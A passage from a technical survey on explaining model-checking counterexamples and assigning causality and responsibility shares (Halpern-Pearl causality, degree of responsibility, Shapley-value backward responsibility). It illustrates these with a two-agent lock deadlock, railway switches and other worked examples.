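The distance also depends on how the model records each event. If one decision by a language model sets ten variables, changing that decision counts as ten differences, while a change of scheduler may count as one. Groce and colleagues acknowledge a related oddity in their own measure, which counts differences in code that neither run executes.

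The larger test was μC/OS-II, the kernel of a real-time operating system, with 2,987 lines of checked code. CBMC found a violation of the locking rules that was not on the developers' list of known problems. The failing run had 43 steps. It took a branch that released a lock and then, because a return statement was missing, continued to code that released the lock again. The nearest passing run skipped that branch.

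*Explaining Abstract Counterexamples*, by Chaki, Groce and Strichman, extends the comparison to abstract models, so the differences between runs are conditions on variables instead of single values. A developer learns more from a result such as "the number of waiting requests was above the limit" than from a change from 504 to 500.

A developer who has only recorded runs to work with can compare a failing run with the most similar passing one. Manos Renieris and Steven Reiss did this with test runs, and Groce and colleagues report that the results depended heavily on the quality of the tests. The method is likely to have the same weakness with agent logs, since two successful logs for the same task may have little in common.

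### Analysis of the failing run alone

Debbi distinguishes these comparisons from methods that use only the counterexample. Chao Wang and colleagues proposed one such method in 2006, based on weakest preconditions. The weakest precondition of a step is the least restrictive condition before the step that guarantees a given condition after it. For an assignment x := e, it is the later condition with x replaced by e.

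In the two-lock run, the developer agent's step is d := 1 and the test-runner agent's step is t := 1. Working backwards from the invariant gives:

| Point in the run | Condition needed for the invariant to hold at the end |
|---|---|
| after both steps | ¬(d = 1 ∧ t = 1) |
| before t := 1 | ¬(d = 1) |
| before d := 1 | ¬(1 = 1), which is false |

No starting state satisfies the last condition, so this sequence of steps always ends in a violation. The contradiction depends on both assignments, so the method returns both. A private step that changes neither d nor t doesn't change the condition, so the method omits it from the explanation. This makes the method useful for long runs with many irrelevant steps.

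Other methods analyze the failing path. *Localizing Program Errors for Cimple Debugging* (Basu, Saha and Smolka) follows the dependencies between variables to extract a shorter sequence of statements from the counterexample. *Error Invariants for Fault Localization via Abstract Interpretation* (Dimovski) computes, for each program location, a condition that holds in every reachable state from which the error may still follow. If this condition is the same before and after a block of code, the block is probably irrelevant to the error.

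These calculations can miss the fault even when they are exact about the path. Ball and colleagues point out that tracing dependencies can mislead when the error is an omission, because the part of the program where the missing statement belongs may not affect the final check. The branch missing from the analyst's protocol in Task 3H is such an omission.

### Actual causality

All these methods have trouble when a failure has a backup cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown. A test that only checks whether the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw therefore wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

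Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causality deals with this by allowing other changes. In plain steps, an event X is a cause of a failure if:

1. X and the failure both happened.
2. There is a set of other events, possibly empty, such that the failure still happens if only these are changed, but no longer happens if X is changed as well.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

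The changes to other events in step 2 form a contingency. Suzy's throw is a cause under the contingency that Billy does not throw, because the bottle then breaks if Suzy throws but not if neither does.

By these simplified steps, Billy's throw is a cause too. Chockler explains that a more detailed model, which records whose rock hits the bottle, can exclude it when combined with further conditions in the full definition. The answer therefore depends on the variables in the model and the version of the definition. The survey by Baier and colleagues lists three versions, which differ mainly in step 2. In the most recent one, Halpern allows only contingencies that hold other variables at their actual values.

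### Marking the causes in a trace

*Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) applies the definition to hardware traces. A trace is a table with one value, 0 or 1, for each signal in each clock cycle. A value is a cause if, under some contingency, flipping it stops the trace from violating the formula. IBM's verification platform RuleBase marks the causes with red dots on a timing diagram.

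Suppose a rule requires signals a, b and c to be on in every cycle, and all three are off in the first cycle of a trace. Flipping a alone doesn't remove the violation, because b and c are still off. But if b and c are flipped first, that violation remains only until a is flipped too. So a is a cause, and by the same argument so are b and c. RuleBase marks all three in the first cycle and ignores later violations, on the grounds that the first is usually the most interesting.

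Beer and colleagues prove that finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete. A direct search tries every possible contingency for every value. A trace with 10 signals and 20 cycles has 200 values, each with 2¹⁹⁹ possible contingencies. Their approximation goes through the formula and the trace together and marks the values that make the relevant parts of the formula false. Its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula and of the trace.

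The approximation can mark values that are not causes. For example, take the formula "a holds until (b holds until c)" and a trace where a is on in the first cycle and everything else is off. The approximation marks b in the first cycle, but b is not a cause there by the exact definition, because a is already on in that cycle and turning b on as well would not help satisfy the formula.

Beer and colleagues report that the marks matched users' intuition on all their examples and helped users understand counterexamples substantially faster. They support this with worked examples and users' experience rather than a measured comparison. Chockler writes that RuleBase users rely on the tool extensively and that the approximation is exact on all but contrived examples.

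For the two-lock run, the method marks d = 1 and t = 1 in the last state. This shows how the run violates the invariant, but not how the agents reached that state. Beer and colleagues designed the tool for this narrower task because the engineer who checks a hardware design is often not the one who debugs it. The method also flips values without checking whether the system could produce the result.

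However, it needs only a trace and a formula, so a developer without a model of the system could apply it to a log of an agent's tool calls and a rule such as "authentication must precede data access". The marks would show which calls broke the rule, which is useful when the rule has many conditions and the log is long.

### Degree of responsibility

Halpern and Pearl's definition says only whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern added a number, the degree of responsibility, which is

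1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event becomes decisive. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote is decisive. For one voter to become decisive, five others have to switch sides, which makes the result 6 to 5. So k = 5, and each voter has degree 1/6. If the result is already 6 to 5, each of the six voters on the winning side is decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1.

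The same calculation gives each of the three signals that are all off a degree of 1/3, because two others have to change before any one of them is decisive. In the two-lock example, changing either agent's lock order is enough to remove the deadlock, so each agent's order has degree 1.

These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 2 for the lock orders, 6 for the close election and 11/6 for the unanimous one. The Shapley value is an alternative that does divide a total. The degree also depends on how many changes a contingency contains, not on how plausible they are, so one very unlikely change gives the same degree as one ordinary change.

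Chockler says studies have found that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people assign responsibility. Computing the degree in full is intractable for all but very small systems, so a developer can set a threshold and look only for causes above it. With a threshold of 1/3, for example, the search can ignore contingencies with more than two changes.

When the developer is unsure which model is right, Chockler and Halpern average the degree over the possible models, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the lock service never takes a lock back, in which case each lock order has degree 1. If the service does take locks back, there is no deadlock and the degree is 0, so the average is 0.8. They call this average the degree of blame, although here it measures only uncertainty about the lock service, not moral fault.

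### Two tests for a set of components

Sometimes the developer wants to know which components to repair and has no access to their code. Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, assume that only one failing run and a specification of each component are available. They ask two questions about a set of components:

- Would the correct behaviour of this set have prevented the failure?
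- Would the faults of this set have produced the failure even if all other components had behaved correctly?

In one example, three components share a battery and together may use at most 31 units of energy per step. Component C3 allocates the energy. If C2 uses more than its allocation, C3 has to reduce its use by the excess in the next step. In step 2, C2 uses 18 units instead of 12, so C3 should drop from 7 units to 1 in step 3, but it doesn't.

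| Component | Units allowed in step 3 | Units used in step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 6 | 6 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| C3 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | | 33 |

If C2 had kept to its allocation throughout, C3 could have kept using 7 units, and the total would have been 25. If C3 had reduced its use as required, the total would have been 27. The answer to the first question is therefore yes for each component alone, since correcting either one would have prevented the failure. The answer to the second is no for each alone, since the failure needed both faults. C3 would have compensated for C2's fault if it had worked correctly, and would have had nothing to compensate for if C2 had.

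To answer these questions, Dimitrova and colleagues have to guess what a faulty component would have done if the others had behaved differently. One assumption is that the fault occurs only with the exact inputs from the observed run. Another also allows the component to repeat its old outputs whatever its new inputs are. The same set can pass the first test under one assumption and fail it under the other.

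Neither assumption suits a language model very well, since a new input may lead to a new mistake. A developer who can rerun the agents should therefore treat a positive answer to the first question as a hypothesis and test it. Dimitrova and colleagues support their method with definitions, algorithms and worked examples. These show that the method is consistent, but not how well it works on real failures.

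The method also requires that the whole system meet its requirement whenever every component meets its specification. In the two-lock example, the system fails its requirement even though both agents meet their specifications. Since neither agent is faulty, no set of agents passes either test.

If the developer now adds the rule "take REPO before BUILD" to both specifications, the test-runner agent breaks it and passes both tests on its own. This result depends entirely on which rule the developer chose, because with the opposite rule the developer agent would pass instead.

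The tests are more useful when agents have an agreed protocol and one of them departs from it, as happened in the deadlocks that remained under TraceFix's monitor.

### Event orders and temporal patterns

Florian Leitner-Fischer and Stefan Leue developed causality checking, which looks for causes among events and takes their order into account. Baier and colleagues' survey describes this line of work as inspired by Halpern and Pearl. Causality checking expresses each cause as a formula in event order logic, which describes how events relate in time. The first version covered failures in which the system reaches a bad state, and later work extended it to general temporal formulas.

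In the two-lock model, the cause in words would be:

> The developer agent takes REPO and the test-runner agent takes BUILD, in either order, and neither agent takes its second lock in between.

This description covers both counterexamples, so it no longer matters which one the checker found first. It also covers all 705,432 counterexamples in the version with private work. The last condition is necessary because if the developer agent takes BUILD straight after REPO, it finishes and there is no deadlock.

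To find such a description, the checker has to examine passing runs as well as failing ones, so it can't stop at the first counterexample. For a large model, this may take too much computation. The description also covers only events in the model, so it leaves out the fixed lock orders.

When a failure is an infinite run, a finite list of events is not enough to describe its cause. In 2022, Norine Coenen and colleagues proposed temporal causality for systems that keep interacting with their environment. They define a cause as a temporal property and test it by comparing the observed run with the most similar runs that lack that property.

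In the run where the test-runner agent repeats its rounds forever, the developer agent never obtains both locks. An obvious candidate for the cause is that the scheduler never picks the developer agent. In the most similar runs where the scheduler does pick the developer agent, it does so only once. Either the developer agent's request is refused, or the developer agent takes REPO and the two agents deadlock. It still never obtains both locks, so the candidate fails the test.

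A better candidate is that the scheduler never picks the developer agent twice in a row, starting when both locks are free. If it did so even once, the developer agent would get both locks. This pattern passes the test, so the developer learns that giving the developer agent an occasional turn would not be enough.

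## Dividing responsibility among states with the Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total, so a developer deciding where in a run to look first may prefer shares that do. In their 2024 paper on backward responsibility, Baier and colleagues compute such shares for the states of a model. For every set of states, they check whether different choices in those states could have avoided the failure. They average the results with the Shapley value, a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a gain among players who cooperate.

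### A game about who chooses the next step

The method began as a measure of forward responsibility, which does not depend on a particular failure. In *Responsibility and verification*, Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021) assign each state an "importance" based on a two-player game. For a safety property, Safe tries to avoid the bad state forever, and Reach tries to get there. The developer picks a coalition of states. Safe chooses the next step in those states, and Reach chooses it in all the others. The coalition wins if Safe can avoid the bad state whatever Reach does.

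Putting a state in the coalition only means that a player who wants to avoid the failure chooses the next step from that state.

In the two-lock model, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) are the only states with more than one possible next step. Safe wins if it controls any two of them, but not if it controls only one. If Safe controls only (1,0), for example, Reach goes from (0,0) to (0,1) and then to the deadlock. If Safe controls (0,0) and (1,0), it can repeat (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) forever. The three states are therefore interchangeable, and each has a forward share of 1/3.

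Mascle and colleagues contrast this with an older measure by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, which flips the truth of a fact in some states and checks whether the property still holds. Mascle and colleagues leave the system unmodified and change only who makes the choices already in the model. A fixed lock order therefore cannot receive a share of responsibility, because the model contains no choice about it.

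### Fixing the run that failed

Baier and colleagues bring in the counterexample by "engraving" it in the model. They take every state on the failing run that is not in the coalition and delete all its arrows except the one that the run followed. For a run ρ₀ρ₁…ρₖ and a coalition C, the remaining arrows →′ are

- ρᵢ →′ ρᵢ₊₁, if ρᵢ is not in C;
- s →′ s′ for every original arrow s → s′, if s is in C or off the run.

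Engraving keeps the game close to the original run. The player Safe can change the outcome only through its choices at states in the coalition, and the other states on the run keep their original transitions.

The counterexample contains no information about states the run never visited, so the method needs an assumption about them. In the pessimistic version, Reach chooses the next step in every state that is off the run and outside the coalition. In the optimistic version, Safe chooses there too. Reach then has no decisions left, because each remaining state has only the arrow that the run followed.

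A standard algorithm finds the winner. It starts with the set of bad states and keeps adding states from which Reach can force a bad state. It adds a state controlled by Reach if at least one of that state's arrows leads into the set, and a state controlled by Safe only if all its arrows do. Safe wins if the initial state is still outside the set when no more states can be added.

In the pessimistic version, with the counterexample (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and a coalition containing only (0,0), the set starts with (1,1). State (1,0) joins because its one remaining arrow leads to (1,1), and (0,1) joins because Reach can go from there to (1,1). Both arrows from (0,0) now lead into the set, so (0,0) joins and the coalition loses. If the coalition also contains (0,1), Safe can go from there to (0,2), so neither (0,1) nor (0,0) joins the set and the coalition wins.

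The table gives the result for every coalition of the three states that have a choice.

| Coalition | Forward | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | loses | loses | loses |
| (0,0) | loses | loses | wins |
| (1,0) | loses | wins | wins |
| (0,1) | loses | loses | loses |
| (0,0), (1,0) | wins | wins | wins |
| (0,0), (0,1) | wins | wins | wins |
| (1,0), (0,1) | wins | wins | wins |
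| all three | wins | wins | wins |

State (1,0) is a winning coalition on its own in both backward versions because Safe can let the developer agent take BUILD. From state (0,0), the only way to avoid (1,0) is to go to (0,1). That move is enough in the optimistic version, which assumes the next step from (0,1) is harmless. In the pessimistic version, the coalition must also include (0,1).

### From winning coalitions to shares

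Let v(C) be 1 if coalition C wins and 0 if it loses, and let n be the number of states. The Shapley value of a state s is

Shap(s) = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(C ∪ {s}) − v(C) ),

where the sum runs over all coalitions C that do not contain s. The difference in the last bracket is 1 if adding s turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. In the first case, Baier and colleagues call C and s a critical pair. The factor in square brackets is the weight of the pair, which depends only on the size of C. With three states, the weight is 1/3 if C is empty, 1/6 if it has one member and 1/3 if it has two.

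In the pessimistic version, (1,0) turns three losing coalitions into winning ones: the empty coalition, the one with only (0,0) and the one with only (0,1). Its share is 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. States (0,0) and (0,1) each make a difference only when joining the coalition containing only the other, so each has a share of 1/6.

Equivalently, if the states join the coalition one at a time in random order, a state's share is the probability that the coalition starts to win when that state joins.

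| Order of joining | Pessimistic: wins once this state joins | Optimistic: wins once this state joins |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| (1,0), (0,0), (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| (0,1), (0,0), (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) |

State (1,0) appears in four of the six rows of the pessimistic column, so its share is again 2/3. In the optimistic column, (0,0) and (1,0) appear three times each, so each has a share of 1/2, and (0,1) has a share of 0.

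The other three states have only one next step each, so their shares are 0. Mascle and colleagues prove that parts with a share of 0 do not affect the shares of the rest, so the calculation can leave out these three states.

The railway with three switches has the same values, with s₁ corresponding to (0,0), s₂ to (1,0) and s₃ to (0,1). The train passed s₁ and s₂ before its accident, and s₃ was on the branch it did not take. The pessimistic shares are 1/6 for s₁, 2/3 for s₂ and 1/6 for s₃, and the optimistic shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

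The shares add up to 1 if the model contains at least one run that avoids the bad state. Otherwise, no coalition can win and every share is 0.

### Why optimistic shares are equal

In the optimistic version, all states with a positive share have the same share, because every winning coalition includes a state that could win alone.

To see this, take a winning coalition. Since Reach has no decisions to make, Safe's strategy produces a single play that never reaches the bad state. This play must leave the failing run, and it can do so only at states in the coalition. Pick the furthest state along the run at which the play leaves. Suppose Safe now controls only this state and the states off the run. The play follows the failing run to the chosen state and leaves the run there as before. If it returns to the run at an earlier point, it reaches the chosen state again and leaves again. It cannot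 return at a later point, because the original play would then have followed the run to the bad state. The chosen state therefore wins alone.

Let w be the number of states that can win alone. If the states join the coalition in random order, it starts to win when the first of these w states joins. Each of them is equally likely to be first, so each has a share of 1/w, and all other states have a share of 0. Every state with a positive share lies on the failing run, because adding a state off the run to the coalition makes no difference when Safe already controls it.

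Baier and colleagues call optimistic responsibility a yes-or-no question. They illustrate it with peg solitaire on a triangular board of 15 holes, 14 of which contain a peg at the start. In each move, the player jumps one peg over a neighbouring peg into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg. The player wins by leaving a single peg and loses when several pegs remain and none can jump. In their example, the player got stuck after 12 moves with two pegs left.

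A position has a positive optimistic share if a different move there could still have led to a win. The last such position in the lost game came after seven moves, with seven pegs on the board. A sequence of six moves from there would have won, but the player's eighth move made the game unwinnable. The player went on for four more moves. The optimistic version suits this puzzle because no opponent can interfere after a better choice.

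The same test resolves the earlier difficulty with failures that surface late. When the agents do private work between their lock requests, once the deadlock is certain, every later state has a share of 0 in both versions because every continuation from it fails.

Not every kind of property guarantees equal shares. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to requirements such as "this state occurs infinitely often". In one of its examples, Safe can meet the requirement by going round a loop that leaves the failing run at two states. Neither state wins alone, but the two win together, so both have a positive share. The positive optimistic shares in this example are not all equal.

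### A misrouted train in Dresden

The pessimistic version can rank states by responsibility. Baier and colleagues show this on a model of the tracks at Dresden Central Station, where a train arrived at the wrong platform. Switch 35 has 3/4 of the responsibility, and switches 36, 37 and 42 have 1/12 each.

Switch 35 could have sent the train to the right platform on its own. The other three switches could have done so only if all of them had been in the correct position. If the four switches join a coalition in random order, the coalition starts to win when switch 35 joins, unless the other three have all joined first. Switch 35 joins last with probability 1/4, so its share of the responsibility is 3/4. When it does join last, the coalition starts to win when the third of the other switches joins. Each of those three is equally likely to be third, so each gets a share of 1/12.

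Another route to the right platform runs through switches 34, 39, 40 and 41, but all four have a share of 0. This route also passes through switch 35, so any coalition that could use the route already contains a switch that wins alone. A share of 0 can therefore mean either that the failure was already certain at that state or that control over the state adds nothing to what other states can do.

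### The cost of computing the shares

Computing optimistic shares for safety properties takes polynomial time. For each state, the program gives Safe control of that state alone and solves the resulting game. Solving each game takes time proportional to the size of the model, so the total time grows roughly with the square of that size. The number of states whose control alone lets Safe win then determines all the shares.

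Pessimistic shares are harder to compute, since a state may matter only in combination with others. Deciding whether a state has a positive share is NP-complete. Given a suitable coalition, a program can check it quickly by solving one game without the state and one with it. But no known method finds such a coalition quickly in every model, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Baier and colleagues prove the hardness by turning every forward problem into a backward one. They add a new initial state with two arrows, one to the old initial state and one to a bad state, and take the single step into the bad state as the counterexample. If a coalition lacks the new state, it loses immediately, because the engraving leaves only the arrow to the bad state. Otherwise it can move to the old initial state and play the forward game from there. A fast method for computing pessimistic shares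 would therefore also compute forward shares quickly. Mascle and colleagues had already shown, by encoding logical formulas as models, that deciding whether a forward share is positive is NP-complete.

Computing the exact share is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, such as how many assignments make a formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists. The 2024 paper proves only that computing the share is #P-hard, while the 2025 paper lists it as #P-complete after restating the task as counting a state's critical pairs. Deciding whether a share exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard and needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but its exact complexity is unknown.

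The number of coalitions makes the Shapley value hard to compute in practice. Three states with a choice form 8 coalitions, and thirty form more than a billion. Larger models need shortcuts such as sampling coalitions, grouping states, or using refinement, which splits groups only where necessary.

### Whether a state off the run should have a share

State (0,1) has a pessimistic share of 1/6 even though the failing run never reached it. Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual causality would exclude this state because it requires that a cause actually happened. Baier and colleagues admit that such a share may seem counterintuitive, but they argue that s₁ in the railway example could have avoided the accident only with the help of s₃, so it is natural that the two states share the responsibility.

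The two-lock example gives a more practical reason to use the pessimistic shares. Suppose the developer notices the share of (0,0) and changes the scheduler so that the test-runner agent always moves first from there. The system then goes to (0,1), where the developer agent can still take REPO and complete the deadlock. This change prevents the deadlock only if combined with a second change at (0,1). The pessimistic shares reflect this dependence, but the optimistic shares, 1/2 for (0,0) and 0 for (0,1), do not.

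The 2/3 share for (1,0) does not mean that repairing this state would be enough. State (1,0) wins alone only because the engraving forces the step from (0,0) to (1,0). In the real system, the next round may go to (0,1) instead and deadlock there. The forward column of the table shows that no single state can rule out the deadlock over all runs. A backward share is evidence about only one failure, so the developer still has to check any repair on the whole model.

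Sometimes the developer knows, perhaps from recordings, what would have happened off the run. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) defines causal backward responsibility, which uses this knowledge. Every player has a fixed strategy, which is a rule for what the player does in each situation. A coalition is responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by changing only its own strategy. In the two-lock example, if the test-runner agent would have gone on from (0,1) to take REPO, state (0,0) could have avoided the deadlock alone, and the shares are the optimistic ones. If the developer agent would have taken REPO first, the shares are the pessimistic ones.

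The same paper separates what players could have done from what they knew. Ten marksmen form a firing squad, and exactly one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. If the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has the entire causal share, because the prisoner would have lived if that marksman alone had not fired. In the strategic version, which takes knowledge into account, each marksman has a share of 1/10, because they could have been certain of sparing the prisoner only if all ten had held their fire.

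The two-lock game has no such uncertainty, because Safe always knows the complete state. This assumption is realistic for a lock service, which tracks who holds each lock, but it overstates what the developer agent could have done if that agent cannot see whether BUILD is free.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and the smallest coalition

Baier and colleagues do not depend on the Shapley value in particular. They define responsibility for any general power index, a rule that replaces the Shapley weights with other weights p₀, …, pₙ₋₁ for coalitions of each size. The only condition is that the weights of all coalitions without the state add up to 1:

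Σₖ (n−1 choose k) · pₖ = 1, for k from 0 to n − 1.

The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight, pₖ = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. It is the probability that a state turns a coalition from losing to winning if a coin toss decides whether each other state is in the coalition. Another alternative uses only the smallest coalition C that the state turns from losing to winning, and assigns the state 1/(|C| + 1). This has the same form as the degree of responsibility, but counts controlled states instead of changes to events.

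For the pessimistic version of the two-lock example, the measures give:

| Measure | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Smallest coalition | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

All three rank the states in the same order. The same is true for the Dresden switches, where the Banzhaf value is 7/8 for switch 35 and 1/8 for each of the other three.

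The smallest-coalition measure loses information in larger models. Mascle and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly tests a server and has a backup server. The system must make infinitely many tests and receive only finitely many wrong answers. Four states matter: one where the system may wait or start another test, one where it picks a server, and one for each server. A coalition wins if it contains the waiting state and at least two of the other three. The waiting state has a forward share of 1/2, compared with 1/6 for each of the others, because it is the only indispensable state. The smallest-coalition measure gives all four 1/3, because the smallest winning coalitions have three states and each of the four belongs to at least one of them. Baier, Klatt and colleagues add that this measure can rank a state with one small critical coalition above a state with hundreds of slightly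 larger ones.

The argument for Shapley over Banzhaf is weaker. Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value in their experiments because it is the most widely used power index, and Baier, Funke and Majumdar chose it because it is familiar and canonical. Its practical advantage is that the shares add up to 1, so they are easy to read as parts of a whole. But the Banzhaf value also has a clear meaning, and neither value's weights are based on evidence about how developers find faults. The two values rank players differently in some cooperative games. The method cannot justify a developer's decision that depends on whether a share is 2/3 or 3/4.

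Shares are also comparable only within one game. Baier, Funke and Majumdar warn against comparing their values across types of responsibility, plays or models. Switch 35 has a share of 3/4 and state (1,0) has 2/3, but this does not make the switch more responsible for its failure than (1,0) is for the deadlock. The developer also can't compare one state's shares across two counterexamples, because they measure different things. In the mirror-image run through (0,1), state (0,1) has 2/3 and (1,0) has only 1/6.

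### How timing and detail change the shares

The pessimistic version has a weakness when agents do private work between lock requests. Suppose again that each agent does ten private steps after taking its first lock, and consider a run in which the test-runner agent takes BUILD immediately after the developer agent takes REPO. To avoid the deadlock from that point, the developer agent has to finish all ten private steps and take BUILD before the test-runner agent moves. The ten states in between are off the run, so Reach can let the test-runner agent move in any of them. A coalition therefore needs 11 states, whereas (1,0) was enough without the private steps. If the test-runner agent starts instead, the coalition needs (0,0) and 11 states off the run.

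In a random order of these 23 states, each of the first 11 has about 4.7 per cent of the responsibility and each of the other 12 has about 4.0 per cent, so the state where the test-runner agent took BUILD no longer stands out.

The result is very different if the test-runner agent takes BUILD only after the developer agent has finished its private work. The engraved run now leads through the private steps without interference, and control over the last state before the test-runner agent's request is enough, so this state has a share of 12/13, or about 92 per cent. The two runs have the same length and the same mismatch between lock orders, and differ only in the timing of one request.

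In both runs, the optimistic shares are 1/2 for (0,0) and 1/2 for the state where the test-runner agent took BUILD. They are a more stable guide here because they do not depend on how many later choices have to go well. A developer who wants the pessimistic ranking can treat all the states of one agent's private work as a single player. This restores the shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in both runs.

### When the choice is the scheduler's

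The 2/3 share for (1,0) applies to a point in the run where a different order would have helped. It does not identify which component is at fault, because the scheduler makes the choice in this state.

In *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems*, Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) add the scheduler to the model as an explicit component. They split every step in two, so that the scheduler first picks a component and that component then moves. In the two-lock model, each agent has only one possible step once the scheduler has picked it. The scheduler therefore makes every real choice, so its share of responsibility is 1 and each agent's is 0.

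The scheduler also had a share of 1 in one of their models of the dining philosophers. In that model, the scheduler chose both which philosopher moved next and which fork she took. They then rewrote the model so that each philosopher first chooses a fork and then takes it in a separate step. The scheduler's share fell to 0.5, and the components received the rest. They conclude that such results are "very sensitive to the specific modelling details" and suggest refining a model in which only the scheduler is responsible.

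The scheduler's share is useful if the developer controls the scheduler. For example, a lock service could refuse BUILD to the test-runner agent while the developer agent holds REPO. But if network delays decide the order in which the agents act, the developer has to treat scheduling as part of the environment and leave it out of every coalition. No coalition can then avoid the deadlock, so all shares are 0. The developer can still learn from this that the fault lies in something the model treats as fixed, which here is the order in which each agent takes its locks.

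To give the lock orders a share of responsibility, the developer has to model them as choices. Suppose each agent chooses its lock order once at the start, and the developer agent chooses before the test-runner agent. In the failing run, the developer agent chooses to lock REPO first, and the test-runner agent then chooses to lock BUILD first. The test-runner agent could have avoided the deadlock alone by choosing the other order. A different choice by the developer agent would have helped only if the test-runner agent had still chosen BUILD first, and that later choice is not on the failing run. The game has the same form as the railway example, so the pessimistic shares are 2/3 for the test-runner agent's choice, 1/6 for the developer agent's choice and 1/6 for the choice outside the failing run.

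If the model lets the test-runner agent pick first, the 2/3 goes to the developer agent's choice. The real agents are the same in both cases, and changing either one's order removes the deadlock. The optimistic version gives each agent's choice 1/2 whichever picks first, so it is better when the order of the choices is only a feature of the model.

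## Assigning responsibility to whole components in large models

The exact calculation of responsibility shares works for up to about 30 states with a choice. Sampling and grouping make larger models manageable. Even for small models, a developer usually wants the name of an agent, a controller or a tool server, not a list of states. Grouping can also produce shares for these components if each group contains the choices of one component.

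### Sampling coalitions

In their 2024 paper, Baier and colleagues estimate shares by testing randomly chosen coalitions. For each size i, the program draws yᵢ coalitions that do not contain the state s and counts the number xᵢ that s turns from losing to winning. Under the Shapley value, all the coalitions of one size together have a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of states. The estimate therefore simplifies to

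Shap(s) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢ/yᵢ, for i from 0 to n − 1.

In the pessimistic version of the two-lock example, state (1,0) makes a difference to the empty coalition and to both coalitions of size 1, but not to the one of size 2. Testing all of them gives (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, as before. State (0,0) makes a difference to only one of the two coalitions of size 1, so its share is (0 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/6. A program that drew only one coalition of size 1 would estimate 0 or 1/3 for (0,0). Both estimates are wrong, but their average is the correct value, 1/6. The estimator is unbiased in this sense as long as the program samples every size at least once.

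Baier and colleagues ran the program 20 times on each model for 1, 10 and 60 seconds. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimates from a reference value.

| Model | States | 1 second | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three generals deciding whether to attack | 20 | 0.0017 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Five dining philosophers | 393 | 0.0135 | 0.0049 | 0.0022 |
| Anonymous message routing | 1,198 | 0.0120 | 0.0041 | 0.0018 |
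| Eight generals | 1,280 | 0.0909 (too few samples) | 0.0242 | 0.0104 |

Ten times as much sampling reduces the error to about a third. Larger models need more time because each sample takes longer. In one second, the program drew about two million samples for the model with three generals but only 7,900 for the one with eight.

Nobody can compute the exact shares for the larger models, so the reference value is the average of the 60-second runs. The figures for these models therefore show how closely the runs agree, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true shares. An error of 0.01 matters little for a state with a share of 1/2, but it would hide the ranking of a hundred states with shares of about 0.01 each.

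If the estimated shares consistently add up to much less than 1, the program has probably missed important coalitions, because the true shares add up to 1 whenever some run avoids the failure. This happened with eight generals after one second, when the program had drawn only about six samples for each possible coalition size. A total close to 1 is less informative, since the program may still have divided it wrongly among the states.

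### Treating several states as one player

The developer can also group states and include or exclude each group as a unit when forming coalitions. The number of coalitions then depends on the number of groups, while the time to test each coalition grows only linearly with the size of the model.

Baier and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the railway example in which five switches replace the third. The first switch can send the train to any of the five.

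| Player | Share with separate switches | Share with the five as one group |
|---|---|---|
| First switch | 0.3571 | 1/6 |
| Second switch | 0.5238 | 2/3 |
| Each of the five extra switches | 0.0238 | – |
| All five extra switches | 0.119 (sum) | 1/6 |

The second switch could have avoided the accident alone. A coalition without it needs the first switch and any one of the five switches. Each of the five gets a small share of the responsibility because any of the other four can replace it, and the first switch gets a larger share than before because it has more possible partners. Treating the five as one component restores the shares of the original example. This grouping is better if one controller operates all five, because the shares then don't depend on how many switches it operates.

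The five separate shares add up to 0.119, but the group's share is about 0.167, so a developer can't find a component's share by adding up the shares of its states. Grouping can even reduce a positive share to 0. In the two-lock example, suppose that (0,0) and (1,0) form one group and (0,1) and (0,2) form another. The first group can avoid the deadlock alone, so its share is 1 and the second group's is 0, although (0,1) had a share of 1/6 on its own.

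Baier, Klatt and colleagues make the same point with a pair of states that has a share of 0 although its members have shares of 1/2 and 1/4. The general point is correct, but the figures must be wrong, because only three states in the example have positive shares. Three states can join a coalition in six orders, so each share must be a multiple of 1/6, and 1/4 is not.

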